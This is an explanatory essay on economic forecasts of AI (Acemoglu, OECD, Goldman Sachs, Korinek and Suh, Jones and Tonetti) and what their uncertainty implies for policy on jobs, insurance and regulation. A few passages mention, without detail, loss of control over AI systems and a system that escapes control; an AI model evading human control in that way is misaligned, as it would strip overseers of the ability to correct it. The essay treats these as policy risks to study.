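# How uncertainty about AI's economic effects bears on the case for policy action

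## The question and the ideas needed to follow it

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that performs tasks that would otherwise require human judgement, such as writing, programming or reading medical scans. Since the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, economists have tried to forecast how it will affect output, wages and jobs. Published estimates of the boost to annual growth range from 0.1 per cent to 30 per cent, according to AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026). Governments meanwhile have to write budgets, labour law and rules for AI companies, and some researchers warn them of harms much worse than a recession. It is not obvious how a modest or uncertain economic forecast should affect governments' plans.

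Suppose a finance minister has two advisers who both accept a forecast that AI will raise output by less than one per cent over ten years. One concludes that no action is needed, because a technology with so small an effect can hardly do much damage. The other concludes that the country would lose almost nothing by slowing AI down, and that even a small chance of disaster would outweigh the benefit. They disagree about whether a small benefit implies a small harm, and a growth forecast cannot settle that question.

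### What the forecasts measure

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the money value of the final goods and services that a country produces in a given period. Statisticians remove the effect of rising prices to get real GDP, and "growth" normally means the yearly increase in real GDP. *Measuring GDP*, an explainer from the International Monetary Fund (IMF), warns that GDP leaves out unpaid work at home and does not measure how evenly income is spread. GDP also leaves out a danger that has not yet hurt anyone, unless people are already spending money to guard against it.

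Productivity is output relative to the inputs used to make it. The usual measure for a new technology is total factor productivity (TFP), which is output per combined unit of labour and capital (machines, buildings and software). Labour productivity is output per hour worked. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics' *What’s the difference between Labor Productivity and Total Factor Productivity?* illustrates the difference with firms that dig trenches. Alice's firm digs a mile a day with ten workers. Bob's firm digs the same mile with two workers and an excavator that costs as much as eight workers. Bob's labour productivity is five times Alice's, but their TFP is the same because their combined inputs cost the same. Carlos also has two workers and an excavator but digs a mile and a half a day, so his TFP is 50% higher than Bob's.

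If Alice reorganised her firm to look like Bob's, eight of her ten workers would lose their jobs, but output and TFP would not change. The loss across the whole economy would be smaller, because building excavators also takes workers. The example therefore implies, though the agency does not say so, that a technology can replace many workers with little effect on TFP.

TFP and GDP forecasts also measure different things. The Bureau of Labor Statistics estimates that productivity growth accounts for about a third of long-run output growth; the rest comes from more workers and more capital. Forecasts can cover different periods, too. AI Frontiers compares a productivity gain of 0.71 per cent, forecast by the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu, with annual growth of 18 per cent in scenarios by Anton Korinek of the University of Virginia, and calls the difference 25-fold. But Acemoglu's figure is a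 ten-year total, or about 0.07 per cent a year, so the gap is about ten times wider, even before accounting for the difference between productivity and GDP.

Diffusion is the spread of a technology from first demonstration to wide use, and much of the disagreement is about how long it takes. The Knight First Amendment Institute's essay *AI as normal technology*, which predicts that AI will spread as electricity and the internet did, distinguishes between inventing new AI methods, making products with them, and people deciding to use those products. Productivity rises only when people use the products. Electricity's productivity gains in factories took nearly forty years to become clear after Edison's first central power station, because owners first had to rebuild their plants around production lines. The essay cites early data showing a similar gap for AI. In August 2024, 40 per cent of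 American adults used generative AI, but most used it so seldom that it accounted for between 0.5 and 3.5 per cent of working hours.

A growth forecast can be low because the forecaster thinks AI systems won't be able to do very much, or because the forecaster thinks they will be able to do a great deal but firms will be slow to use them. Both views may produce the same number, but they have different implications for how dangerous AI could be. The opposite extreme from a low forecast is transformative AI, meaning AI that would change the economy at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

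### Three kinds of risk, four kinds of action

"Risk" covers harms that have little in common. Displacement is the loss of jobs or wages by workers whose tasks AI takes over. Misuse is harm that people deliberately cause with AI's help, from fraud to, at worst, a biological weapon. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science by more than 100 experts, defines loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. Misuse and loss of control can pose catastrophic risk, the chance of harm on the scale of mass death, human extinction or permanent loss of human control. Investigators have documented many AI-assisted scams, but the case for worrying about loss of control rests on laboratory studies, modelling and theory.

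Governments can respond in four broad ways:

- measuring, which means collecting data on jobs, on how people use AI and on what goes wrong;
- preparing and insuring, for instance through unemployment insurance, retraining, early-warning systems or better-defended infrastructure;
- steering, or using policy to change which kinds of AI companies build, usually towards AI that complements workers;
- restricting or slowing, through licences, export controls, bans on releasing certain models, or a pause in development.

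An argument about one risk and one response often fails when applied to another. For example, a forecast that AI will add little to growth is no reason to neglect policies on jobs, such as unemployment insurance. Acemoglu is the best-known sceptic about AI's productivity gains, yet he told Guggenheim (2026), in *AI & Tech Brief*, that AI is likely to displace 10 per cent of jobs within the next decade. The example of the trench-diggers shows why these two views are consistent.

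AI can raise growth only if a great many firms change how they work, but one group with access to a capable model may be enough for an attack. A low growth forecast that rests on slow diffusion therefore gives little reason to worry less about attacks, though one that rests on the systems being weak gives more. The Knight First Amendment Institute's essay instead treats risks, like benefits, as arising mainly when people deploy AI. That view is persuasive for a faulty diagnostic tool, which can hurt patients only in hospitals that use it. It is less persuasive for an attacker, who has no regulator to satisfy and no workforce to retrain.

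A good argument for measuring AI's effects does not automatically justify restricting AI. Counting the workers who lose their jobs to AI costs little and does no damage if the fear proves unfounded. But limiting powerful AI to a handful of licensed companies may reduce one risk and increase another. The same essay acknowledges that such limits might help to contain a superintelligent system, but objects that they would also concentrate economic power and leave society with fewer defenders. Freely available models help competition and defence, but they make a system that escapes control harder to contain.

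### Expected value, irreversibility and option value

The expected value of a choice is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. For example, a raffle ticket with a one in ten chance of a £50 prize has an expected value of £5. People who worry about catastrophe often reason this way, since a small probability multiplied by an enormous loss can still be a large number. The Knight First Amendment Institute's essay rejects this method for AI. Car insurers have records of past accidents and poker players can work out the odds from the deck, but nobody has similar grounds for estimating the probability of an AI disaster, and personal estimates often differ by orders of magnitude. This objection undermines any precise calculation, but a government still has to choose, because doing nothing is also a choice made under uncertainty.

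A step is irreversible if nobody can undo it once it proves harmful. Cutting down an old oak is one example. Option value is what people gain by keeping a choice open until they know more. A traveller who pays extra for a refundable ticket is buying this kind of value.

The two ideas belong together, and a forest shows how. In the OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter on environmental decisions, an owner can clear a forest for farming or preserve it, without yet knowing how valuable it is. If it proves valuable and the owner keeps it, the total benefit is 320; if it proves nearly worthless and the owner keeps it anyway, 60; if the owner keeps it for now and clears it later, 140. Add two assumptions to complete the sum: the odds are even, and clearing the forest today is worth 200. Then

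- clearing now is worth 200;
- preserving for ever is worth (320 + 60) / 2 = 190;
- waiting, then preserving a valuable forest or clearing a worthless one, is worth (320 + 140) / 2 = 230.

Clearing is better than preserving if those are the only two choices. If waiting is also allowed, it is worth 30 more than clearing, the best immediate commitment, and this difference is the option value.

The OECD points out that the owner gains nothing by waiting if the forest's value will be just as uncertain next year. The case for waiting also depends on which choice is irreversible, and both acting and waiting may be. In climate policy, money spent on cutting emissions is hard to recover, but so is a stable climate after years of delay. Option value alone therefore favours neither acting early nor waiting. Policymakers face the same problem with AI, which Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma".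 Acting early may entrench rules that do not work, while waiting for proof may leave society exposed. In the worst case, a government waits past the point of no return, after which people can no longer do much to reduce the risk from AI.

Firms and households put off hiring and large purchases when the future is unclear and the decision would be costly to reverse. In *Why uncertainty about artificial intelligence matters for the economy*, Reyes built an index from news articles that mention AI, the economy and uncertainty together. Reyes estimated that after a sudden rise in the index, US share prices fell by about 1.1 per cent and wages drifted down by nearly 0.2 per cent, while employment hardly changed. The wage effects are small and the published error bands cover only 68 per cent, so the exact figures deserve little weight. Still, the results make it plausible that uncertainty about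 AI lowers wages before the technology has changed workers' jobs.

### A low forecast and an uncertain one

The central forecast is the middle of what a forecaster thinks may happen, and the spread is how far the plausible outcomes lie from that middle. "Economists expect little" describes the central forecast, while "economists do not know" describes the spread, but people often treat them as the same message. An engineer who builds a flood wall needs to know how high the river rises in a bad year as well as its usual height, because two rivers with the same average height may need very different walls.

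Karger and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, surveyed economists, AI company staff, policy researchers, skilled forecasters and the general public. The median respondent in every group expected American GDP to grow by 2.5 per cent a year, only a little above the usual baselines. The uncertainty shows in the study's forecasts for labour force participation, the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one, which is now about 62.6 per cent. If AI progresses rapidly, the economists' median forecast for 2050 is 55 per cent, but the range from the tenth to the ninetieth percentile runs from 45.5 to 61 per cent, as InvestmentNews reported in *Economists expect AI to lift growth, but not transform it*. At the upper end, participation would be only slightly lower than today. At the lower end, it would fall by more than a quarter, partly through ageing, and an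 insurance scheme designed for the median forecast would be far too small.

A wide spread of forecasts does not justify planning around the most dramatic ones. According to AI Frontiers, governments that borrow in expectation of an AI boom may face a debt crisis if it never comes, and governments that plan for modest change may face mass displacement with the old safety net if change is rapid. Disagreement between forecasters also differs from doubt in any one forecaster's mind. Ten economists can each be sure of a different number, but a minister who has no good way to choose among them should still be unsure.

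The two advisers agree that the most likely effect is under one per cent, but neither has told the minister how confident to be in that figure, or whether it is low because AI is weak or because firms are slow to adopt it.

### Four positions

Economists and safety researchers who take up the minister's problem mostly argue for one of four positions, and some combine them:

- Act because of the uncertainty: several organisers and signatories of a statement by more than 200 economists and AI researchers, which Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026) announced, hold that institutions must be ready before anyone can be certain what AI will do.
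- Wait because of the uncertainty: rules that governments write before they understand a technology are likely to be wrong and hard to remove, so they should learn first and commit later.
- Be cautious because the gains are small: the neuroscientist Erik Hoel argues, in The Intrinsic Perspective's *All the existential risk, none of the economic impact*, that a technology which adds a risk of catastrophe and almost nothing to productivity is a bad trade.
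- Do not use growth to judge danger: the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, in *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds*, argues that the point of no return could come years before growth picks up, or years after.

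## How large the economic effects are expected to be

The minister's two advisers share a forecast close to one Acemoglu made in 2024. He got his by multiplying three numbers, and most of the higher forecasts for the next ten years come from changing one or more of them. Forecasts of double-digit growth come from a different kind of model, in which AI eventually performs every task.

### Acemoglu's three numbers

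Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, relies on Hulten's theorem. If a technology makes some tasks cheaper, productivity across the economy rises by roughly those tasks' share of GDP multiplied by the average cost saving. For example, if bakeries account for 2 per cent of GDP and a better oven cuts their costs by 10 per cent, national productivity rises by about 0.2 per cent.

The first two inputs for AI appear in *Goldman sees significant economic upside from AI adoption*, an Investing.com report on a rival forecast, and the third follows from the result:

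- AI could perform or speed up 19.9 per cent of all tasks, which economists call "exposed" tasks.
- Within ten years, firms would find it profitable to automate 23 per cent of the exposed tasks, or 4.6 per cent of all tasks.
- On each of those tasks, AI would save about 14.4 per cent of the cost.

Multiplying 4.6 per cent by 14.4 per cent gives a TFP gain of 0.66 per cent over the whole decade. *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*, in its National Bureau of Economic Research working paper version, presents this as an upper limit. GDP would rise more, by about 1.1 per cent, because firms would also invest in more equipment. AI Frontiers quotes a TFP gain of 0.71 per cent, which comes from an April 2024 draft and implies a saving of just over 15 per cent per task.

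These numbers help to show whether the forecast is low because AI is weak or because firms are slow to adopt it, which the advisers left open. If firms automated every exposed task instead of 23 per cent of them, TFP would rise by only 2.9 per cent in ten years. Firms therefore miss more than three quarters of the possible gain because adoption is unprofitable or slow, but even the full gain would be modest, because Acemoglu thinks AI can help with only a fifth of tasks.

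Acemoglu bases his low expectations on a distinction between easy and hard tasks, according to AI Frontiers. In an easy task, such as transcribing a recording, the steps are clear and anyone can check the result. In a hard task, such as finding the cause of a patient's cough or choosing whom to hire, success depends on a lot of context and may not be obvious for years. Acemoglu argues that without a clear measure of success, AI can only imitate what an average person would do. Korinek replies that difficulty is a matter of degree, and that AI will take on harder tasks as systems improve.

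The draft that circulated in April 2024 could draw only on experiments with earlier systems, most of them much weaker than those firms can buy now. Its calculation may still be right about adoption, since firms do not reorganise every time a better model comes out. Its assumption that the share of tasks AI can do will stay fixed for a decade is less well supported.

### What the OECD and Goldman Sachs change

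OECD economists Filippucci, Gal and Schief (2024) use Acemoglu's framework in *Miracle or Myth* and estimate that AI will add 0.25 to 0.6 percentage points a year to American TFP growth over ten years. That comes to roughly 2.5 to 6 per cent in total, or four to nine times Acemoglu's figure.

In *Macroeconomic productivity gains from Artificial Intelligence in G7 economies*, Filippucci, Gal and colleagues extend the work to the G7, a group of seven large rich economies, and replace all three of Acemoglu's numbers. They assume that AI improves performance on a task by 30 per cent, which is the average of the three most precise experimental estimates and about twice the saving he uses. They let exposure vary by sector, with between 50 and 80 per cent of tasks exposed in finance, software and professional services, but only about 10 to 30 per cent in farming, mining and construction. They also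 estimate how many firms will use AI in their core business by 2034, rather than which tasks are profitable to automate. Their estimate for the United States is between 30 and about 60 per cent of firms, depending on whether AI spreads like electricity, like computers and the internet, or like mobile phones.

In a rough calculation, productivity gains vary widely with task exposure and AI adoption. In a finance industry where half of all tasks are exposed and 30 per cent of firms adopt AI, productivity rises by 4.5 per cent over the decade (0.5 × 0.3 × 0.3). With 80 per cent exposure and 60 per cent adoption, it rises by 14.4 per cent. In a construction industry with 10 per cent exposure and slow adoption, it rises by 0.9 per cent.

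The national gain can be larger or smaller than the average gain across sectors. Cheaper legal work lowers costs for the businesses that buy it, which adds to the gain. But demand for contracts is limited, so if legal work gets cheap while building and nursing stay expensive, a growing share of spending goes to the industries that improve slowly. This reduces the gain, an effect economists call Baumol's cost disease. Filippucci and colleagues point out that AI would add more if robots allowed it to help with manual work as well.

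Their final estimate is that AI would add 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points a year to American labour productivity growth. The computing boom that began in the mid-1990s added about 1 to 1.5 points a year, so the top of the range would be a boom of similar size. The exposure figures are based on the language models of 2023, in some scenarios with extra software built on top, and no scenario includes a more capable kind of AI.

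Goldman Sachs' 2023 study, as described in American Action Forum's *AI and the Labor Market*, estimated that AI could take over about a quarter of tasks across the economy, far more than Acemoglu's 4.6 per cent. The study rated the tasks in each occupation by importance and complexity. It found that about two thirds of American jobs were exposed to AI, and that in most of those jobs AI could replace 25 to 50 per cent of the workload. Goldman Sachs' *AI may start to boost US GDP in 2027* estimates that AI would raise American productivity growth by 1.5 percentage points a year over a ten-year period of widespread adoption.

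The larger task share does not by itself produce the 15 per cent cumulative gain in labour productivity that Goldman Sachs expects. Using 25 per cent instead of 4.6 per cent in Acemoglu's calculation raises his estimate only to about 3.6 per cent. Much of the remaining difference arises because Goldman counts gains from displaced workers who move to other productive work and from entirely new tasks, and Acemoglu counts neither. Goldman's economists estimate that these assumptions and the task share together explain over 80 per cent of the gap between the two estimates. They also concede that many exposed tasks may not be worth automating within ten years, and that the gains may arrive late.

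That concession narrows the dispute, because part of it is about when the gains will come, not how large they will eventually be. Fortune (2026) reported that in January 2026 the bank's analysts still put two of their inputs, the share of work hours that AI could automate and the productivity gain, at 25 per cent and 15 per cent, despite nearly three years of better models. Official forecasts also remain low. *The Impact of AI and Future-Proofing the Economy* (2026), a note for a September meeting of European finance ministers, cites IMF research that puts Europe's average gain at around 1 per cent over five years.

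### How a model reaches 18 per cent

In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), Korinek and Suh examine what happens if AI can eventually do all the work that people do. AGI (artificial general intelligence) is AI that can perform any cognitive work a human can. They rank tasks by how much computation each requires and assume that AI moves up the ranking as computing power grows. If there are always harder tasks left, and AI takes over about 1 per cent of the remaining ones each year, output grows at the familiar 2 per cent a year. If there is a hardest task and AI reaches it within 20 years, growth settles at 18 per cent a year.

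The difference comes from what happens when a country adds capital. Today, a firm that buys a second excavator also needs a second driver, and since drivers are scarce each extra machine adds less than the one before. Once machines can do every task, another machine can take the driver's place. Extra capital then stays as productive as the capital before it, and people can reinvest what it earns in still more machines. The growth rate in that economy is

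growth = (A − ρ − δ) / η

Here A is the yearly output of one unit of capital, which Korinek and Suh set at 0.5. The symbol δ is the share of capital that wears out each year (0.1), ρ is how strongly people prefer to consume now rather than later (0.04), and η is how much they dislike uneven consumption over time (2). So growth is (0.5 − 0.04 − 0.1) / 2 = 0.18, or 18% a year.

The 18 per cent growth rate therefore depends heavily on the chosen values. If A were 0.3, growth would be 8 per cent. The model's saving formula also implies that people invest 56 per cent of what they produce. If they invested only 20 per cent, new machines would just replace those that wear out and the economy would not grow.

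Korinek and Suh also change the structure of the model. When they add an input in fixed supply, such as land or minerals, capital eventually stops accumulating and growth stops. When they instead let AI automate research, technology improves faster and faster, and output becomes infinite in finite time. No real economy could do that, so the result is best read as meaning that growth would speed up until something outside the model stopped it.

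Korinek's *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) assumes, for the sake of clarity, that AGI arrives and that robots capable of any physical work follow soon after. The 18 per cent figure depends on those assumptions and is not his estimate of what is likely. In this scenario, wages rise at first but collapse before automation is complete. If full automation takes five years instead of 20, the collapse comes after about three.

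### Why very capable AI may add little for a long time

Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, accepts that AI may one day do everything a person can, but he still expects the large gains to take decades. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), he attributes the delay to "weak links", the tasks that AI does not yet do and that everything else depends on. A desktop computer today has 100 million times more transistors than people had access to in the 1970s, but its owner is nowhere near 100 million times more productive, because someone still has to decide what to calculate next.

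Jones's essay appeared in the summer 2026 issue of the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*. The journal's managing editor, who writes the blog Conversable Economist, concludes from it that the effect on growth will be modest "for a decade or two, anyway". Jones's own summary gives no such period. He also warns that weak links may hold back AI's benefits while making its dangers arrive sooner.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, work out the mathematics. The key quantity is the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. If σ is below one, every task is essential, and an unlimited supply of some tasks still leaves total output finite. Suppose AI makes tasks that account for a share s of GDP infinitely productive. Output is then multiplied by

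(1 / (1 − s))^(σ / (1 − σ))

Software is about 2 per cent of American GDP. With σ at 0.5, infinite software would make the country only about 2 per cent richer. Jones and Tonetti also suppose that AI does half of all paid work, a share worth about a third of GDP, with infinite productivity. With σ at 0.3, the value they prefer, GDP would see a one-time rise of about 19 per cent. Spread over 20 years, that would add less than one percentage point a year to growth.

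The estimate is weakest in its assumption about σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks. The same automation raises GDP by 50 per cent if σ is 0.5 and more than triples it if σ is 0.75. Jones and Tonetti cite an estimate by Young that the elasticity between capital and labour is around 0.4 to 0.5. This supports a value of σ below one, but substitution between capital and labour is not quite the same as substitution between tasks, and past data may be a poor guide to an economy in which AI has taken over most office work.

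They also simulate growth over time. Automation helps people find new ideas, which leads to more automation, so growth speeds up. In one simulation, machines across private business keep improving relative to people by 3.6 percentage points a year, the pace inferred from past data. Growth reaches only 2.5 per cent by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13 per cent above the old trend. In the other simulation, machines everywhere improve as quickly as they have in the computer industry. Growth passes 6 per cent by 2030, nears 10 per cent by 2040 and becomes infinite shortly before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need a person.

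These numbers are provisional. By May 2026, the fast simulation in Jones's lecture slides showed growth of 13 per cent in 2040, up from nearly 10. The historical measurement behind them is also unusual, because Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool which tasks firms had automated in each period, a step they call "heroic".

Critics mostly dispute the timing. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) predicts growth of at least 30 per cent by 2040, because it predicts earlier automation than even Jones's fast simulation does. Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) attributes most of the disagreement between economists and AI optimists to how seriously each group takes bottlenecks. The following table compares the main forecasts.

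| Forecast | AI it assumes | Main assumption | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | Systems known by early 2024 | Firms profitably automate 4.6% of tasks | TFP up 0.66% in total over ten years |
| Filippucci and colleagues | Language models of 2023, some with added software | 30% to about 60% of US firms use AI in core work by 2034 | US labour productivity growth up 0.4 to 1.3 points a year |
| Goldman Sachs | Generative AI, first assessed in 2023 | AI takes over 25% of tasks | US productivity growth up 1.5 points a year |
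| Jones and Tonetti, slow case | Machines that improve at the historical pace | Weak links persist for decades | Growth of 2.5% a year by 2075 |
| Jones and Tonetti, fast case | Machines that all improve like computers | Weak links disappear sooner | Growth of nearly 10% a year by 2040 |
| *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* | Future AGI with capable robots | AI can do every task within 20 years | Growth of 18% a year |

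### What the data show so far

American labour productivity grew by about 1.3 per cent a year from 2013 to 2019 and has grown by 2.4 per cent a year since 2022. This looks like the boost that AI optimists predicted, but *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, offers another explanation. Many firms kept more staff than they needed in 2020 and 2021 because they expected demand to recover, and they have since let the surplus staff go. Cutting those hours raises output per hour even if firms have adopted no new technology.

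The national figures fit that account. Output has grown at about its old pace, while growth in labour input has slowed by about 1.3 percentage points a year. In the internet boom of 1995 to 2000, by contrast, output growth rose from about 3 per cent a year to about 5 per cent. The Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco's measure of total factor productivity (TFP), which removes the effect of working existing staff and equipment harder, grew by 0.07 per cent in the year to the first quarter of 2026.

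CSIS then compared industries. If AI were responsible, the industries most exposed to it should have cut hours or raised productivity the most. None of the six exposure measures predicted either change, including one built from about two million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI model. The extent to which an industry had kept surplus workers did predict where hours growth fell, even after CSIS accounted for AI exposure.

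This is good evidence against a large AI effect early in the acceleration, but weaker evidence about the present, because the detailed industry productivity figures end in 2024, before firms could buy the systems of 2025 and 2026. CSIS also acknowledges that individual firms may be gaining in ways that industry totals do not show. The question matters for the federal budget because the Congressional Budget Office added an AI-related productivity gain to its baseline forecast in February 2026. CSIS estimates that if the whole labour-driven part of the acceleration reversed, the federal government would have to borrow about $2.2 trillion more over ten years than it expects.

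*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), by the Stanford economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, uses payroll records from ADP, which processes wages for millions of Americans. It compares workers in occupations with different levels of AI exposure, before and after generative AI came into wide use in late 2022. Among 22- to 25-year-olds, employment in the most exposed occupations fell by 13 per cent relative to the less exposed, even after controlling for shocks to particular firms. Older workers in the same occupations did not see a similar fall.

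Employment can fall among beginners while national productivity stays flat, since beginners are a small part of the workforce. But interest rates were also rising in late 2022 and a hiring boom in technology was ending, and both are hard to rule out completely as causes of the fall. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market is still in the first inning* advises scepticism about even the most robust early findings, because previous technologies took years or decades to show up in economic data.

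Firms' accounts of their own plans have shifted a little. *AI is not to blame for labor market woes (yet)* (Axios, 2025) reported a Goldman Sachs survey of 100 of the bank's investment bankers about their clients. It found that 37 per cent of companies were using AI but only 11 per cent were using it to reduce headcount. By March 2026, according to Fortune (2026), Goldman Sachs had reviewed company earnings and found a "nascent reluctance to hire" among firms that expected productivity gains later. The share of managers who mentioned AI when discussing layoffs or hiring freezes was modest but rising. Managers have reasons to blame AI rather than weak sales, so this evidence is suggestive at most. If the shift is real, some displacement will come before the productivity gains that are supposed to justify it.

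In the March 2026 survey in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the median growth forecast was only half a percentage point above the standard medium-run forecast, even though the median respondent in every group expected substantial advances in AI capabilities by 2030. The two answers together are more useful than the growth forecast alone because they show that respondents expect a great deal of AI progress to add only a little growth, which is close to Jones's position and some way from Acemoglu's.

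Financial markets provide another check, because investors lose money if they are wrong. People who expect to be much richer soon have less reason to save and more reason to borrow, so interest rates should rise. In Korinek and Suh's model, the interest rate after inflation equals 4 per cent plus twice the growth rate, so it is 8 per cent at 2 per cent growth and 40 per cent at 18 per cent growth. Actual rates are well below even 8 per cent, so the model's levels deserve little trust, but a rise of that size would be obvious. Government bond markets have shown no such rise, so lenders as a whole do not seem to expect explosive growth during the life of their bonds.

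Share prices are harder to interpret than interest rates, because high prices for technology companies show that investors expect large profits there, which is compatible with slow growth elsewhere. Korinek recommends watching both but describes markets as noisy and prone to booms and busts. CSIS notes that technology shares had fallen sharply the week before it published, as investors reconsidered how profitable AI would be. High interest rates could also reflect fear of a catastrophe rather than expected growth, since people who feared one would see little point in saving.

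### Inputs, structure or capability

Acemoglu, the OECD economists and Goldman Sachs differ mostly in their assumptions about how many tasks AI can help with, how many firms will use it and how much each will save. Statistical agencies can measure adoption and savings, so this part of the disagreement should shrink. AI Frontiers suggests watching wages too. If copywriters' pay falls while that of nurses and electricians holds up, AI is automating only the easy tasks, as Acemoglu expects. If pay gaps between occupations close faster than retraining could explain, it is also automating the hard ones. In May 2026, AI Frontiers judged that this evidence favoured the sceptics, but noted that the optimists' predictions are mostly about later years.

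Other disagreements concern the structure of the economy. Better adoption surveys will not show whether abundant cheap office work can make up for a shortage of nurses or land, because that depends on σ and on fixed resources. Averaging the forecasts does not help either, since the midpoint between Acemoglu's 0.07 per cent a year and Korinek's 18 per cent is about 9 per cent, which neither model supports.

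Jones's and Korinek's models are more alike than their headline numbers. Both treat tasks as hard to substitute for one another, with an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 0.3 in Jones and Tonetti's simulations and 0.5 in Korinek and Suh's. Both find that growth takes off once no essential task needs a person. They differ mainly on how soon AI and robots will be able to do all of those tasks.

Growth statistics may be slow to settle that question. In Jones and Tonetti's slow simulation, growth looks the same for the first 75 years whether machines eventually do every task or people remain essential for 3 per cent of them. Eventually, growth explodes in the first case and falls back to a very low rate in the second.

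## Economists who would act now and economists who would wait

On 13 July 2026 four economists published "We Must Act Now", a four-sentence statement. They wrote that AI may become radically more powerful within ten years, and that this could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, in far less time. In their view, it could put many people out of work and also greatly raise living standards. They concluded that economists, policymakers and technology leaders must act now to understand how transformative AI would affect the economy and to create the "incentives, guardrails, and institutions" that would steer AI towards complementing people.

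The statement's organisers were Erik Brynjolfsson of Stanford, Ajay Agrawal of the University of Toronto, Anton Korinek, and Tom Cunningham of METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. More than 200 economists and AI researchers, including 16 Nobel laureates, had signed it when the Stanford Digital Economy Lab announced it. Within days the number was approaching 2,000, according to Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications*. The signatories ranged from Paul Krugman on the left to Niall Ferguson and Tyler Cowen on the right, and included former policymakers such as Jason Furman and Gina Raimondo. Axios attributed this breadth to the statement's "tight and vague" wording.

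Mordecai Kurz, a Stanford economist, signed the statement but thought it was too weak because it gave governments no principle to follow (Guggenheim, *AI's Economic Reckoning*, 2026). Acemoglu would not sign the first draft and helped revise it, according to a post of his that the economics blogger Noah Smith quotes in *Why I Didn't Sign the "We Must Act Now" Statement (Yet)* (2026).

Acemoglu signed even though he expects AI to raise productivity by less than one per cent in a decade, and he calls steering it "a first priority". He told Guggenheim that AI's improvement around the end of 2025 had surprised him, especially in coding. He still thinks it unrealistic that AI agents will do 40 or 50 per cent of entry-level jobs within a couple of years, a prediction he attributed to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. His case for acting depends on AI displacing workers and on his belief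 that companies are designing it to replace people, so it would be just as strong if growth never picked up.

### Why the signatories would not wait

When the statement came out, Korinek said that steam, electricity and computers each gave societies decades to adapt, but that AI may give them only a few years, and "waiting for certainty means arriving too late".

Whether a government can wait for clear evidence and still act in time depends on how quickly AI displaces workers. Suppose a government needs five years to design, pass and staff an insurance scheme for displaced workers, and starts only when official figures show clear damage. If displacement takes thirty years and becomes visible after five, the scheme opens in year ten and covers two thirds of the transition. If displacement takes six years and becomes visible after two, the scheme opens in year seven, after the transition has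 ended.

Five years may be optimistic. Senior Democrats told Guggenheim privately in July that they saw little advantage in publishing a bill on the most advanced AI before the next Congress, when they expected to control the House. One aide asked why the party should negotiate with itself before it knew what that Congress would look like.

Economists disagree about how fast AI will change the economy. The Berkeley economist Brad DeLong (2026), in a comment on a repost of Smith's essay, writes that since 1870, waves of new technology have typically taken about 30 years to work through the economy. He isn't convinced that this one will take only ten, though he thinks it might. Korinek's argument holds despite that doubt, because it requires rapid change to be plausible but not necessarily likely.

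Michael Spence, a Nobel laureate at New York University, gave uncertainty about the size and timing of AI's effects as one of his reasons for an "all hands on deck" approach. The survey of economists by Karger and colleagues supports his view that these effects are uncertain. Most respondents expected slightly faster growth, but Oman Observer's *Economists once dismissed the AI job threat, but not anymore* reported that they also described a plausible, though unlikely, scenario in which AI improves rapidly, inequality grows and millions of jobs disappear. Economists also disagree about whether AI will create or destroy jobs on balance. When the Wall Street Journal asked 16 leading economists in June, eight expected no net change, five expected losses and three expected gains, according to Platformer's *The loudest warning about AI and jobs yet*.

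A wide range of possible outcomes is a good reason to insure against the bad ones. It is a weaker reason to try to steer AI's economic effects, because policymakers who don't know what those effects will be also don't know which changes to make. Spence's statement covers both insurance and steering, but his reasoning supports insurance much better.

Brynjolfsson's main complaint is that nobody can see what is happening. He told the New York Times that better data was one of his highest priorities, and at the launch of the Canaries Dashboard, a jobs tracker, he described the country as "flying blind". The dashboard uses payroll records to follow 4.6 million workers in more than 730 occupations (Lichtenberg, 2026, *We are driving in the fog*).

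Most research about AI and jobs depends on the word "exposed", which has no agreed meaning. Torsten Slok, the chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, compared five measures of exposure. Two use records of what people do with the AI systems Claude and Copilot. The others use human experts' judgments of which skills AI could replace, ChatGPT's ratings of its own usefulness, and counts of how often job advertisements mention AI skills. The measures based on actual use give lower figures, since many things that AI could do are not yet worth paying for. According to Lichtenberg, Slok found that the five measures disagree most about telemarketers, tax preparers and writers, the workers people most often describe as at risk. A minister who wanted to help "exposed" workers would therefore help different people depending on which measure they used.

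Other signatories were more concerned with who decides. Agrawal said that whether AI raises living standards broadly or concentrates wealth depends on how countries redesign their political and economic systems. Newsday reported that Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the University of Montreal, wanted "collective, democratic choices" rather than the market to determine the outcome. This argument does not depend on uncertainty, because someone who knew exactly what AI would do could still want voters to have a say in it.

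### The cost of not knowing

Uncertainty may itself do damage while economists debate whether to act. Juan Reyes, an economist at King's College London, estimated that damage in a paper for the Economic Statistics Centre of Excellence (ESCoE), a British research centre. His main results, described earlier, were a fall in share prices and a slow decline in wages. The conclusions they can support depend partly on how he reached them.

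In *The Macroeconomic Effects of AI Uncertainty* (2026), Reyes started with about 34,000 articles that a news database had labelled as being about AI. He kept those from leading American, British and European outlets that also contained a word about the economy, such as "wage", and a word about uncertainty, such as "risk". His index is the monthly share of such articles, adjusted for differences between newspapers. It jumped when OpenAI released its GPT-4 model in March 2023, when the White House issued an executive order on AI safety that October, and when the Chinese company DeepSeek released a cheap rival model in January 2025.

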